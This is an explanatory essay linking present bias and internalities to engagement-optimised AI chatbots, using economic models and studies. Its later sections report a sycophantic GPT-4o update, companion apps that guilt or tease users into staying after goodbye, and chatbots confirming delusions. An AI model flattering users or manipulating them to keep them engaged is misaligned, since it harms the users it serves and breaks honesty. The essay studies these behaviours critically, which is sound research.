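# Present bias, self-control and the long-run harms of engagement-optimised AI assistants

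## What are hyperbolic discounting and internalities?

In hyperbolic discounting, the value people place on a future reward falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones. People who discount this way make sensible plans for next week and then drop them when next week arrives. An internality is a cost or benefit to a person's future self that they don't fully count when making a choice. The word is modelled on "externality", a cost that falls on other people, such as factory smoke. Economists have used the two ideas mainly to study smoking, saving and diet.

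Both ideas may also apply to AI chatbots. An engagement-optimised assistant is a chatbot trained or designed in ways that increase use or immediate approval, whether or not its developer intended this. A companion chatbot is one that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm or flatter the user more than the facts warrant. These products appeal to users immediately, during the conversation. If they do harm, much of it comes later, such as lost sleep, neglected friendships or the results of bad decisions that seemed good at the time. The theory is about whether users would take those harms into account when choosing, and only evidence can show how large the harms are.

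### Why plans reverse

Most economic models assume exponential discounting. A reward t days away keeps a fraction δ^t of its value, where δ (delta) is a number at or a little below 1. Each extra day of waiting reduces the value by the same percentage, whether that day is tomorrow or three years from now. So an exponential discounter who prefers the larger, later of two rewards while both are far off still prefers it when the smaller one is close.

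Under hyperbolic discounting, a person's preference between two rewards can reverse as the rewards get closer, even if the person learns nothing new about them. In the simplest version, a reward's value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. A person offered 10 units of pleasure today or 15 tomorrow takes the 10, because the 15 is worth only 15 ÷ 2, or 7.5. If the same offer is made ten days ahead, they choose the 15, which is then worth 15 ÷ 12, or 1.25, while the 10 is worth 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. An exponential discounter who also halves a reward for one day's delay would take the 10 both times, because the extra ten days shrink both values by the same factor.

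Economists call it a preference reversal when someone's choice between two options changes as the options get closer. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates this with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. If asked on February 1, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. But when the morning of April 1 comes, most would be inclined to put the work off, even though it means an extra hour.

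That is an appeal to common experience. Experiments also show the pattern, though not under all conditions. According to the psychiatrist Ainslie, animals reverse their preferences in this way. People did not when experimenters paid them small sums during a single session, but they regularly do when the money comes after weeks, months or years, or when the reward is comfort, such as relief from a loud noise. The noise experiment is probably the closest to using a chatbot, which also provides comfort immediately.

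### The β–δ model

True hyperbolas are awkward to calculate with, so much of the later work uses a shortcut. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, took it from Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who had used it in 1968 to model how one generation cares about the next. Seen from today, a person's overall well-being is

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is well-being now, u₁ is well-being one period from now, and so on. The factor δ measures ordinary patience, as before, and β (beta) multiplies all future well-being. If β is 1, the formula is exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the person has present bias, meaning they give extra weight to the present over all later periods. Laibson draws the curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, so a reward loses about 40% of its weight when delayed by one period, then about 1% of what remains with each further period.

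Preference reversals follow from the algebra. Today, a person values the day after tomorrow δ times as much as tomorrow, because β multiplies both days and cancels out. When tomorrow arrives, the ratio drops to βδ, because β now multiplies only the later day. Someone who was patient about those two days becomes impatient about them only because a day has passed.

Ainslie argues in *“Eyes open” self-control* that the β–δ shortcut is inadequate, especially for explaining how people restrain themselves without outside help. A true hyperbola keeps relatively high values at long delays. On his account, this gives people a reason to treat today's choice as a forecast of all their later ones, and so to keep a kind of bargain with themselves. The β–δ formula doesn't capture this, but the omission matters less for the narrower task of working out which costs a person leaves out of a decision, and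 the formula is easy to calculate.

### One evening with a chatbot

Suppose an evening with a chatbot gives a user a benefit of 10 at the time and a harm of 15 afterwards, from losing sleep and not calling a friend. The user knows this. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, so that present bias is the only distortion.

The day before, the pleasure and the cost both lie in the future, so β shrinks both. Opening the app is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 6 − 9 = −3, and the user plans an early night. On the evening itself, the pleasure counts in full and β shrinks only the cost. Opening the app is now worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 10 − 9 = +1, so the user opens it.

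When deciding whether to open the app, the user counts only 9 of the 15. The remaining 6, or (1 − β) × 15, is the internality. Suppose the user must pay a charge of 6 on opening the app. The user now values the evening at 10 − 6 − 9 = −5, the same as its value without discounting, and stays away as planned.

Any charge above 1 would have tipped this particular evening. The figure of 6 is special because it also gets the other evenings right. With no charge, the user opens the app whenever the evening is worth more than 9, although the plan was to open it only for an evening worth more than 15. A charge of 6 lifts the first threshold to the second:

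| Worth of the evening (later cost 15) | Judged the day before | Judged on the spot | On the spot, with a charge of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3 | +1 | −5 |
| 12 | −1.8 | +3 | −3 |
| 20 | +3 | +11 | +5 |

A charge of 2 would have stopped the first evening and allowed the second. The charge also has to be paid immediately. A bill that arrived next month would need to be 10, since the user would weigh it at 0.6. The charge is best read as a measure of the neglected cost, whether or not anyone levies it.

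The analysis so far favours the judgement a person made the day before, and that choice needs some defence. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that welfare comparisons are awkward here in principle, because the premise is that people disagree with themselves at different times. They adopt a "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would wish now for their own future behaviour. That seems reasonable because it gives no single moment special treatment, but it is a value judgement that data cannot settle.

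A woman who gains weight from eating potato chips may have a self-control problem, or she may like chips enough to accept the weight. Both explanations fit her behaviour equally well, but she is eating too many only if she has a self-control problem. Similarly, if someone spends three hours a night with a companion chatbot, we can't tell from the hours alone whether they have a self-control problem or value the time enough to accept the downsides.

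### Foreseeing the lapse

O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish people by whether they foresee their own present bias. A sophisticated user knows they will be as biased tomorrow as they are today, while a naive user expects to follow today's plan. The two can have the same tastes and the same β and still behave differently. On Monday the naive user in the example decides on "just tonight", scores the evening at +1, and sincerely expects to stay off the app on Tuesday. On Tuesday the score is +1 again, so the user opens the app again.

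Knowing about one's own present bias helps with unpleasant tasks, where the effort comes before the benefit, but it can backfire with pleasures. O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example with β = 0.5, which halves the value a person places on later rewards. The person can take a reward only once, and it is worth 6 in the first period, 11 in the second and 21 in the third. Someone without present bias waits for the 21. A naive person passes up the 6 because they expect to wait for the 21, which they value at 10.5, but then takes the 11 in the second period because it is still more than 10.5. A sophisticated person foresees that they would take the 11, which they value at only 5.5 in the first period, so they take the 6 and end up with the least of the three. A person who feels sure of getting hooked eventually can reason in the same way and give in today. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that such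 cases are the exception and that knowing one's weakness helps in most settings, including addiction.

Most people are probably somewhere between the two extremes. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), cite figures on American high-school seniors who smoked. 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expecting to quit did not predict quitting. 74% of those who expected to have stopped were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to carry on.

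Only people who foresee a lapse have a reason to use a commitment device, which is a limit they place on their own later choices, such as a daily cap on an app. In 1956, the economist Robert Strotz gave the example of the Christmas Club, a savings plan with a return so low that it is hard to justify except as a commitment device. Laibson extended the idea to anything that is slow to turn into cash, including pensions and houses, and counted over two-thirds of American household assets in 1994 as illiquid. People also buy houses to live in, so this is weak evidence about self-control. In Laibson's model, financial innovation that makes money easier to get at can leave people worse off, because it removes a delay that had been protecting them.

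Gruber and Köszegi distinguish commitment devices from ordinary quitting aids. A quitting aid makes it less unpleasant to go without, which anybody might want, while a commitment device makes the indulgence itself worse. In one study they mention, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. Someone whose preferences stay the same over time generally has no use for a commitment device.

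When users impose binding caps on themselves, that is fairly good evidence of present bias. But low take-up of screen-time limits does not show that people are content with how much they use a product, because a fully naive user suffers the same internality and never asks for a cap.

### From the money machine to cigarettes

The idea of an internality came from psychology and did not originally mean present bias. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, argued that choices people make in many small instalments, such as how often to exercise or how to divide their leisure time, can be predictably bad by their own standards. "Melioration" was their name for always picking whatever is most rewarding at the moment and ignoring how the choice affects later rewards. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, then defined an internality as what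 occurs when someone "underweighs or ignores a consequence of his or her own behavior" for themselves. They listed three possible reasons, of which only the third resembles present bias (β): the person may be unaware of the consequence, may not know how to respond to it, or may care too little about it because it is remote or obscure.

Their example is a workaholic. Each extra evening at the office slightly damages life at home. As the damage builds, evenings at home become less pleasant and the office more attractive by comparison, so the workaholic stays late more often. In theory, the same mechanism would work with a companion chatbot in place of the office.

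Herrnstein and colleagues also describe laboratory tests, including a 1986 experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to earn two cents per press on either of two keys. The wait after pressing one key was always two seconds shorter than after pressing the other. But the more often a person had used this quicker key in their last ten presses, the longer the wait after either key. The best strategy was to press only the slower key, and pressing only the quicker one earned about two-thirds as much. None of the 17 found the best strategy, and all but one favoured the quicker key.

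The 1993 experiments set a similar trap using a "money machine" on a computer screen, which dropped coins from a left or right hopper. People did worse when the effect of each choice was spread over more of their later choices, which is a bad sign for any habit whose harm builds up over months. Hints helped, but even with the strongest one, which was close to an instruction, only three of 12 people got near the maximum, and several who had chosen badly could state a reasonable rule afterwards.

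People fell into the trap almost only when the reward was faster coins rather than more valuable ones. The researchers offer two explanations. People had to judge the delay by feel, whereas the machine displayed each coin's value. Waiting is also unpleasant right away, whereas people spend the money later. The four researchers disagreed about whether the results of the hint experiment pointed to a failure of understanding, a failure of motivation, or neither.

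*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argues that addiction need not be a mistake. In their model, past use builds up a stock that fades with time. A larger stock makes a person want more, which is habit formation. If the good is harmful, a larger stock also makes any given amount less satisfying, which is tolerance. The addict foresees these effects and weighs the future harm along with the price before deciding. Becker and Murphy think people also get addicted to work, television, religion and other people. In this model, even a strong and harmful chatbot habit is not an internality if the user took that harm into account.

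Gruber and Köszegi kept the habit stock from Becker and Murphy's model but replaced its exponential discounting with Laibson's β and δ. They first tested whether smokers look ahead, by studying the months between a state enacting a cigarette tax rise and the rise taking effect. Birth records, which note how much the mother smokes, showed that smoking among these women fell before the price went up. This rules out a model in which addicts ignore the future altogether. It doesn't show that Becker and Murphy were right, because present-biased smokers would also respond to a coming price rise, and the data were too imprecise to tell the two models apart.

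The models differ a lot on welfare, though. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that smokers do themselves about $30 of harm per pack, counting only early death, which is roughly 100 times the estimated harm to others. They call the whole $30 an internality. The uncounted part, in the sense of the chatbot example, is about $3, because they assume β = 0.9 and a smoker therefore neglects a tenth of the harm. Their corrective tax is lower still, at a dollar or more, partly because sophisticated smokers already hold back a little to restrain their later selves.

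That value of β applies to a "present" one month long, which they chose to match their monthly data, and they say the formula was not designed for policy simulations. The length of the present is a weak point in the β–δ model, and it must be a bigger problem for a product that people may open many times a day.

### Narrow and broad internalities

By 2001, the word "internality" had two meanings. Gruber and Köszegi use it narrowly, for a cost that the user knows about but under-weights because of present bias. Herrnstein and colleagues used it more broadly, for any cost to oneself that goes uncounted, including one the user has never heard of.

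Present bias and ignorance can both be present in the chatbot example. If the true later cost is c and the user believes it is b, the user counts only βb when choosing, which leaves c − βb uncounted. This splits into (1 − β)b, which is due to present bias, and c − b, which is due to ignorance. When the user knew the full cost of 15, the uncounted part was 6, all of it due to present bias. If the user instead believes the cost is only 5, the uncounted part rises to 12, with 2 due to present bias and 10 to ignorance. A user who suspects no cost at all leaves the entire 15 uncounted.

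Naivety falls on the narrow side of the distinction, because naive users can understand what the product does to them and be wrong only about what they will do next. Gruber and Köszegi imagine such a smoker protesting that this one cigarette will do no harm, which would be true if the smoker stopped afterwards.

The two kinds of internality lead to different behaviour. The user who knows the harm is 15 values the evening at −3 in advance but +1 in the moment, and so breaks plans, regrets it and, if sophisticated, may want a cap. The user who believes the harm is 5 values the evening at +3 in advance and +7 in the moment, and so has no plan to break and no use for a cap. Telling people about the harm could change the second user's mind but wouldn't help the first, who already knew.

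Lost sleep is plausibly a harm of the first kind, since people notice it the next morning. Someone whose chatbot has praised a weak business plan is in the second case and may be as pleased with the conversation a week later as they were that night. They have failed to account for a harm, but hyperbolic discounting does not explain why.

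## Why would an assistant optimised for engagement work against its user?

Someone with present bias can stay up too late reading a novel, but the novel is the same whoever reads it. The developer of an online product tries out variants, measures which ones people use more and keeps those. People use some variants more because they get more out of them, and others because they are harder to stop using. A developer who measures only use can't tell these apart and will keep both, even without meaning to exploit anyone.

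*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants its users to be happy but can observe only what they do. It compares the platform to a party host who keeps refilling the bowl of potato chips for guests who may be hoping that someone will take it away.

### When a session outlasts its value

The model treats the user as two decision-makers. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences count as what the user really wants, much as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's "long-run perspective". System 1 reacts only to whatever is on the screen. The user works through a feed of items, such as posts or videos, and four numbers describe what happens:

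- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested. Once it loses interest, the rest of the session is worth nothing to it.
- p is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

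A session then has two stretches. While system 2 is interested, the user gets through 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. After that, system 2 would like to leave but has to wait for an item that fails to hook system 1. The wait adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So, on average,

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

worth to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

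If q = 0.8, v = 2 and W = 1, System 2 stays interested for 5 items, which are worth 5 in total. If p is 0.5, the user also sits through one unwanted item, so the session lasts 6 items and is worth 4. If p is 0.9, there are nine unwanted items, so the session lasts 14 items and is worth −4. System 2 is sophisticated, so it foresees this loss and never opens the app.

| Moreishness (p) | Average length if opened | Worth to the user | Length the platform observes |
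|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | +4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | +2 | 8 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | −4 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As a platform raises p, its sessions double from 5 items to 10, while the user's benefit falls from 5 to zero. If p rises a little further, the user quits "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, if only p varies, the value that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero benefit.

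The platform cannot detect the harm from session length. Suppose it had left p at 0 and found better material, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9. Sessions would also have grown to 10 items, but each would have been worth 10 to the user.

Moreishness is not always bad, since gripping items may also be more enjoyable. If an item's value v rises with its moreishness p (say v = 2 + p), the user does best at a p of about 0.55, with sessions of about 6 items worth 6.5. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.9, where sessions last more than 14 items and are again worth nothing. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, however, a platform that maximises engagement does almost as well for its users as one that knows exactly what they value.

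Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when system 1 plays no part. With p at 0, five items of value 2 give the user a net benefit of 5, while ten items of value 1.3 make a longer session but give a net benefit of only 3. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A chatbot that spreads an answer over several replies could waste even a self-controlled user's time in the same way.

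In this model, users can protect themselves only by staying away, which works only if they know how much a session will harm them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they do. But a user might believe p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9. This user expects a session worth 4, gets one worth −4, and returns the next day unless the experience changes their estimate. If enough users make this mistake, engagement no longer collapses beyond 10 items, and the platform can keep raising p.

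The parameter p is also distinct from β. Kleinberg and colleagues draw on Laibson and on O'Donoghue and Rabin, but they deliberately leave open why system 1 takes over. Either present bias or inattention could cause this, so a product's fit with their model is only weak evidence that its users discount hyperbolically.

### From a feed to a conversation

A chatbot, unlike a feed, waits for the user to type before it continues, and that pause ought to help system 2. In a variation of the model, users have to choose their next item, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the choice interrupts system 1. But the previews on offer can engage system 1 again. If each preview has a 30% chance of doing so, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three will. A question or a row of suggested follow-ups at the end of a chatbot's reply could have the same effect.

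The original model also assumes that items are independent of one another and of anything the user does, but in a conversation each reply depends on what the user has just typed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to algorithms that adapt during a session, with a therapy chatbot as one example. The chatbot's affirming mode keeps people talking but delays their progress. Users can steer it out of this mode by declining to engage, though they then give up any immediate comfort it offers. If the affirming mode keeps people talking twice as long as the useful one, a user has to turn it down more than half the time before the useful mode becomes the better choice for an engagement-maximising algorithm.

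Only users who look far enough ahead will find that worth the trouble. The rest end up with what suits the algorithm. Shirali also shows that a small signal of dislike that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look. A thumbs-down button is close to such a signal, provided the user already knows what to dislike.

The model also treats W as fixed, but heavy use of a companion chatbot could lower it by making the user's alternatives worse. If some friendships lapse and W falls from 1 to 0.5, the session at p = 0.9, which was worth −4, is now worth +3, and the user comes back. The session is worth more only because the evening without the chatbot has got worse, as home life did for Herrnstein and colleagues' workaholic.

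The model's biggest omission, for an assistant, is any harm other than lost time. It doesn't account for someone who enjoys a conversation, stops when they meant to and acts on bad advice the next day. It also omits habit formation, which Kleinberg and colleagues mention as future work.

### Training on approval

Ratings are the best-documented way these incentives reach chatbots. In the standard method, people pick which of two replies they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices, and then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly.

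Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on human ratings works when people can judge success immediately, as with computer code that either runs or doesn't, and fails when they ask for advice about their lives. Raters judge the advice before it has had any effect. Regret or progress may take weeks to appear, and by then it is hard to trace to any particular reply. Training therefore relies on immediate approval, which is plentiful.

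One remedy Kleinberg and colleagues suggest is for platforms to survey users after a session to check whether engagement is tracking benefit. Thumbs-up ratings are close to such a survey, and they should reflect regret a user already feels about an evening's use, but not harms that haven't happened yet. So ratings may partly correct for present bias, but they do very little about users' ignorance of later harms.

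OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave user ratings more influence in training. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

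The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made other changes, including to how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

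Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and it later described this decision as "the wrong call". On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

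This is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning platform. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but it released a sycophantic model because users appeared to want it. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend, so users may have helped to expose the problem as well as cause it. The flattery was blatant, though, and a milder form might have passed for an improvement.

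### What users rate highly

Evidence from a wider range of conversations comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*. The researchers, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto among others, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could "disempower" a user:

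- Reality distortion: the chatbot might leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user lets the chatbot take personal decisions or script personal messages, and sends them as written.

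One model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then graded the rest from "none" to "severe", and more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. These grades measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would still mean 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

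Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to the average conversation. This also held within subject areas, so it isn't just that people rate relationship advice higher than code.

Ratings fell well below average when the transcript contained signs of actual harm to users who had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't really theirs. Some had sent an ex-partner or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had come to hold false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Most of them showed no regret, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed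 conspirators because of those beliefs.

That difference roughly fits the distinction between the two kinds of internality. People rate a conversation lower once they have noticed that it harmed them, and a person with a false belief may never notice the harm. But the low ratings partly result from how the conversations were identified, since expressed regret was one of the signs that the classifier looked for. Regret over a message that went badly also needn't come from present bias, because the sender may have learned something since sending it.

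Caution is also warranted because people choose whether to rate a conversation, each rating covers the whole of it, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Developers also don't have to train on raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the reply that this model scored highest, out of as many as 32, didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common, so the model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for such replies nor corrected for it.

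### Keeping people after goodbye

Ratings are weak evidence about self-control, because a high rating may reflect the user's considered view. A goodbye is better evidence, because someone who types "I'm heading off now" has stated a deliberate, system 2 preference to leave, and whatever keeps them there works against that plan.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chatbot data, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. GPT-4o then played the user in six popular apps, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it used guilt, neediness or a hint of something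 still to come, or refused to let the user go.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five is 37.4%. (The paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match its counts.) Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its clean record shows that a companion can let people leave. The audit doesn't show why the other apps produced the messages. Someone may have trained or designed the apps to send them, but a language model playing a clingy character could also produce them without anyone intending it.

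To test whether such messages work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Participants could leave at any point after that. Those who got a plain goodbye sent 0.23 further messages on average and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Guilt, pressure and a companion that "grabs you by the arm" had smaller effects, of between 0.93 and 1.59 messages. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on a strong bond.

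People's questionnaire answers linked the extra messages to curiosity and, for the pushier farewells, to anger, but not to enjoyment. Among 250 participants who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite, including one who told a pleading companion, "You have been more than enough."

This is the clearest experimental case here of engagement that the user hadn't planned, but it is a small one. The most effective message took up less than a minute and a half of people's time, in a paid study with a companion they had only just met. The experiment shows that a designer can raise p when a user is about to leave, but not that anyone loses a night's sleep as a result.

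### What developers stand to lose

The obvious objection is that a developer who treats users badly will lose them. This partly holds in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where engagement falls to zero once a session becomes a net loss to a user who can foresee it. According to De Freitas and colleagues, many companion apps have session lengths that rival those of gaming platforms but lose a large share of their users in the long run. The appeal of a chatbot that courts its user may also fade with time. A flat monthly fee should help too, because it gives the developer a reason to care about renewals but none to prolong a chat, which costs money to run.

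How much this protects users depends on what they notice. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the farewells and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the plain goodbye scored 46, the needy message 70 and the arm-grabbing one 74. The teasing message, which had kept people longest, scored 43, no worse than the plain goodbye. Commercial pressure would therefore weed out the crude tactics but not the most effective one. It would also leave in place the false beliefs that Claude's users rated above average.

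Users may also punish a developer for making its assistant less agreeable. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a more muted tone, and that the backlash led it to partly restore the earlier model within 24 hours. The backlash alone doesn't show whether those users were defending something that was good for them.

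Developers' incentives depend on how they earn money. Companion apps earn it from subscriptions, in-app purchases and sometimes advertising, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that longer use helps with all three. Anderson and colleagues add that a developer who charges by usage gains from continued conversation even when the user would be better off with less.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three months after the GPT-4o rollback, says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". OpenAI also says it has changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness. At the same time, it introduced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a reminder is an item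 with very low moreishness, which gives system 2 a chance to take over. If many people leave when they see one, the conversation had probably kept them longer than they wanted to stay.

In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. If sessions grow longer while users leave, the platform has good reason to suspect that its content holds their attention without benefiting them. But return visits are good evidence of benefit only if users know about any harm the visits do them and haven't formed a habit, as smokers have when they return to cigarettes daily.

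Return visits also have commercial value in themselves, because advertisers pay to reach users whether they came back out of need or habit. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and includes advertising among the company's sources of revenue, on the condition that ads are clearly labelled and useful.

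## How was the model tested on social media?

People may return to an app because of habit, weak self-control or real benefit. Usage figures can't separate these causes, but an experiment can help by acting on them one at a time. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran one on social media in the spring and summer of 2020, which they describe in *Digital Addiction*.

The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use. Each participant installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds which app was open, but not what the person viewed in it. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers call all of this "social media", although it includes any web browsing on the phone.

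Researchers randomly assigned two treatments independently, so some people got both. One treatment paid people to cut down on social media for three weeks. The other let them set limits on their own use.

### A temporary bonus

For three weeks, the bonus paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use. If social media is habit-forming, people who use it less during those weeks should also want it less after the payments stop. The bonus group learned about the payment three weeks ahead, so they could prepare for it.

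| Weeks of the study | Bonus | Change in daily use, compared with people who got no bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | Announced, not yet paid | −5 minutes |
| 7–9 | Paid | −56 minutes |
| 10–12 | Over | −19 minutes |
| 13–15 | Over | −12 minutes |

The effect outlasted the payments, as habit formation predicts. But people may also have learned something from their time away or let some online contacts lapse, and either would produce the same pattern.

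The weeks before the bonus are more surprising. In Becker and Murphy's model, people who know they will soon want to cut down should start early, because a weaker habit makes cutting down easier. Gruber and Köszegi saw smokers do this before a tax rise. On Allcott and colleagues' estimates, fully forward-looking participants would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day in advance. The actual figure was about 2 minutes. (This leaves out the first half of the waiting period, which had a larger dip that habit doesn't easily explain.)

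Yet participants knew about the habit. They forecast the bonus's lasting effect on their own use fairly accurately but didn't act on that knowledge, much like the money-machine players who could state a sensible rule after choosing badly. Allcott and colleagues treat this as a form of projection bias, in which people choose as if their future tastes will match today's. It is a separate reason for neglecting future harm, because people can know about the harm and care about the future and still fail to connect the two.

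### Limits people set themselves

The second treatment offered a commitment device. People could set a daily limit for each app, and any change took effect the next day, so they always set limits in advance. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some people could extend the limit immediately, others had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and the rest couldn't extend it at all.

Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the people with the tool set one below their usual use at some point, and 78% still had one in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The limits would have cut people's earlier phone use by 53 minutes a day if nobody had extended them. About half of the 22 minutes went to other apps, where people had set fewer limits.

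On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which also suggests they expected trouble sticking to their plans.

Participants also predicted their own use, and could earn a reward for getting within 15 minutes of the true figure. People who received neither treatment used the apps about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, an error of 4%. In the researchers' model, this means they underestimated their self-control problem by about a quarter. They were therefore partly naive but mostly sophisticated, and predicted their behaviour far better than the high-school smokers who expected to quit.

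But the survey made guessing easier by telling people their recent average just beforehand. Most had probably also used these apps for years. Someone new to a companion chatbot has neither advantage and might be much more naive.

### How the model gets to 31%

To combine these results, Allcott and colleagues use a model in which temptation adds a fixed amount to the value of each hour at the moment of choice. This takes the place of β and leads to similar predictions. In its simpler version, daily use is

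x = λs + (ξ + γ − p)/k

Here s is the stock of past use, and λ (lambda) measures how strongly it raises use today. The appeal of the apps when people plan ahead is ξ (xi), the extra pull of temptation is γ (gamma), and any charge is p, all three in dollars an hour. The number k is the charge that would reduce daily use by one hour. After each three-week period, the stock becomes ρ(s + x), where ρ (rho) is the share that carries over.

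The calculation has three steps:

1. A payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours. So k is 2.50 ÷ 0.93, or about 2.68.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. If they removed all temptation and did nothing else, γ is 2.68 × 0.405, or about $1.09 an hour. A charge of that size would bring people down to the use they would choose in advance, like the charge of 6 in the chatbot example.
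3. The bonus effect faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, which gives a ρ of about 0.30 and a λ of about 1.15. With these values, habit accounts for about 49% of long-run use. Removing temptation cuts use by 24.3 minutes directly, which weakens the habit, which cuts use again, and so on. The total is 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day.

That is 31% of the original 153 minutes. In other words, participants would use these apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems.

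Only about half of this reduction showed up in the experiment. The rest comes from the third step, which the data don't support very well, so the 16% is more reliable than the 31%. If weaker habits gradually reduced people's use, the effect of the limits should have grown. Instead, it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices.

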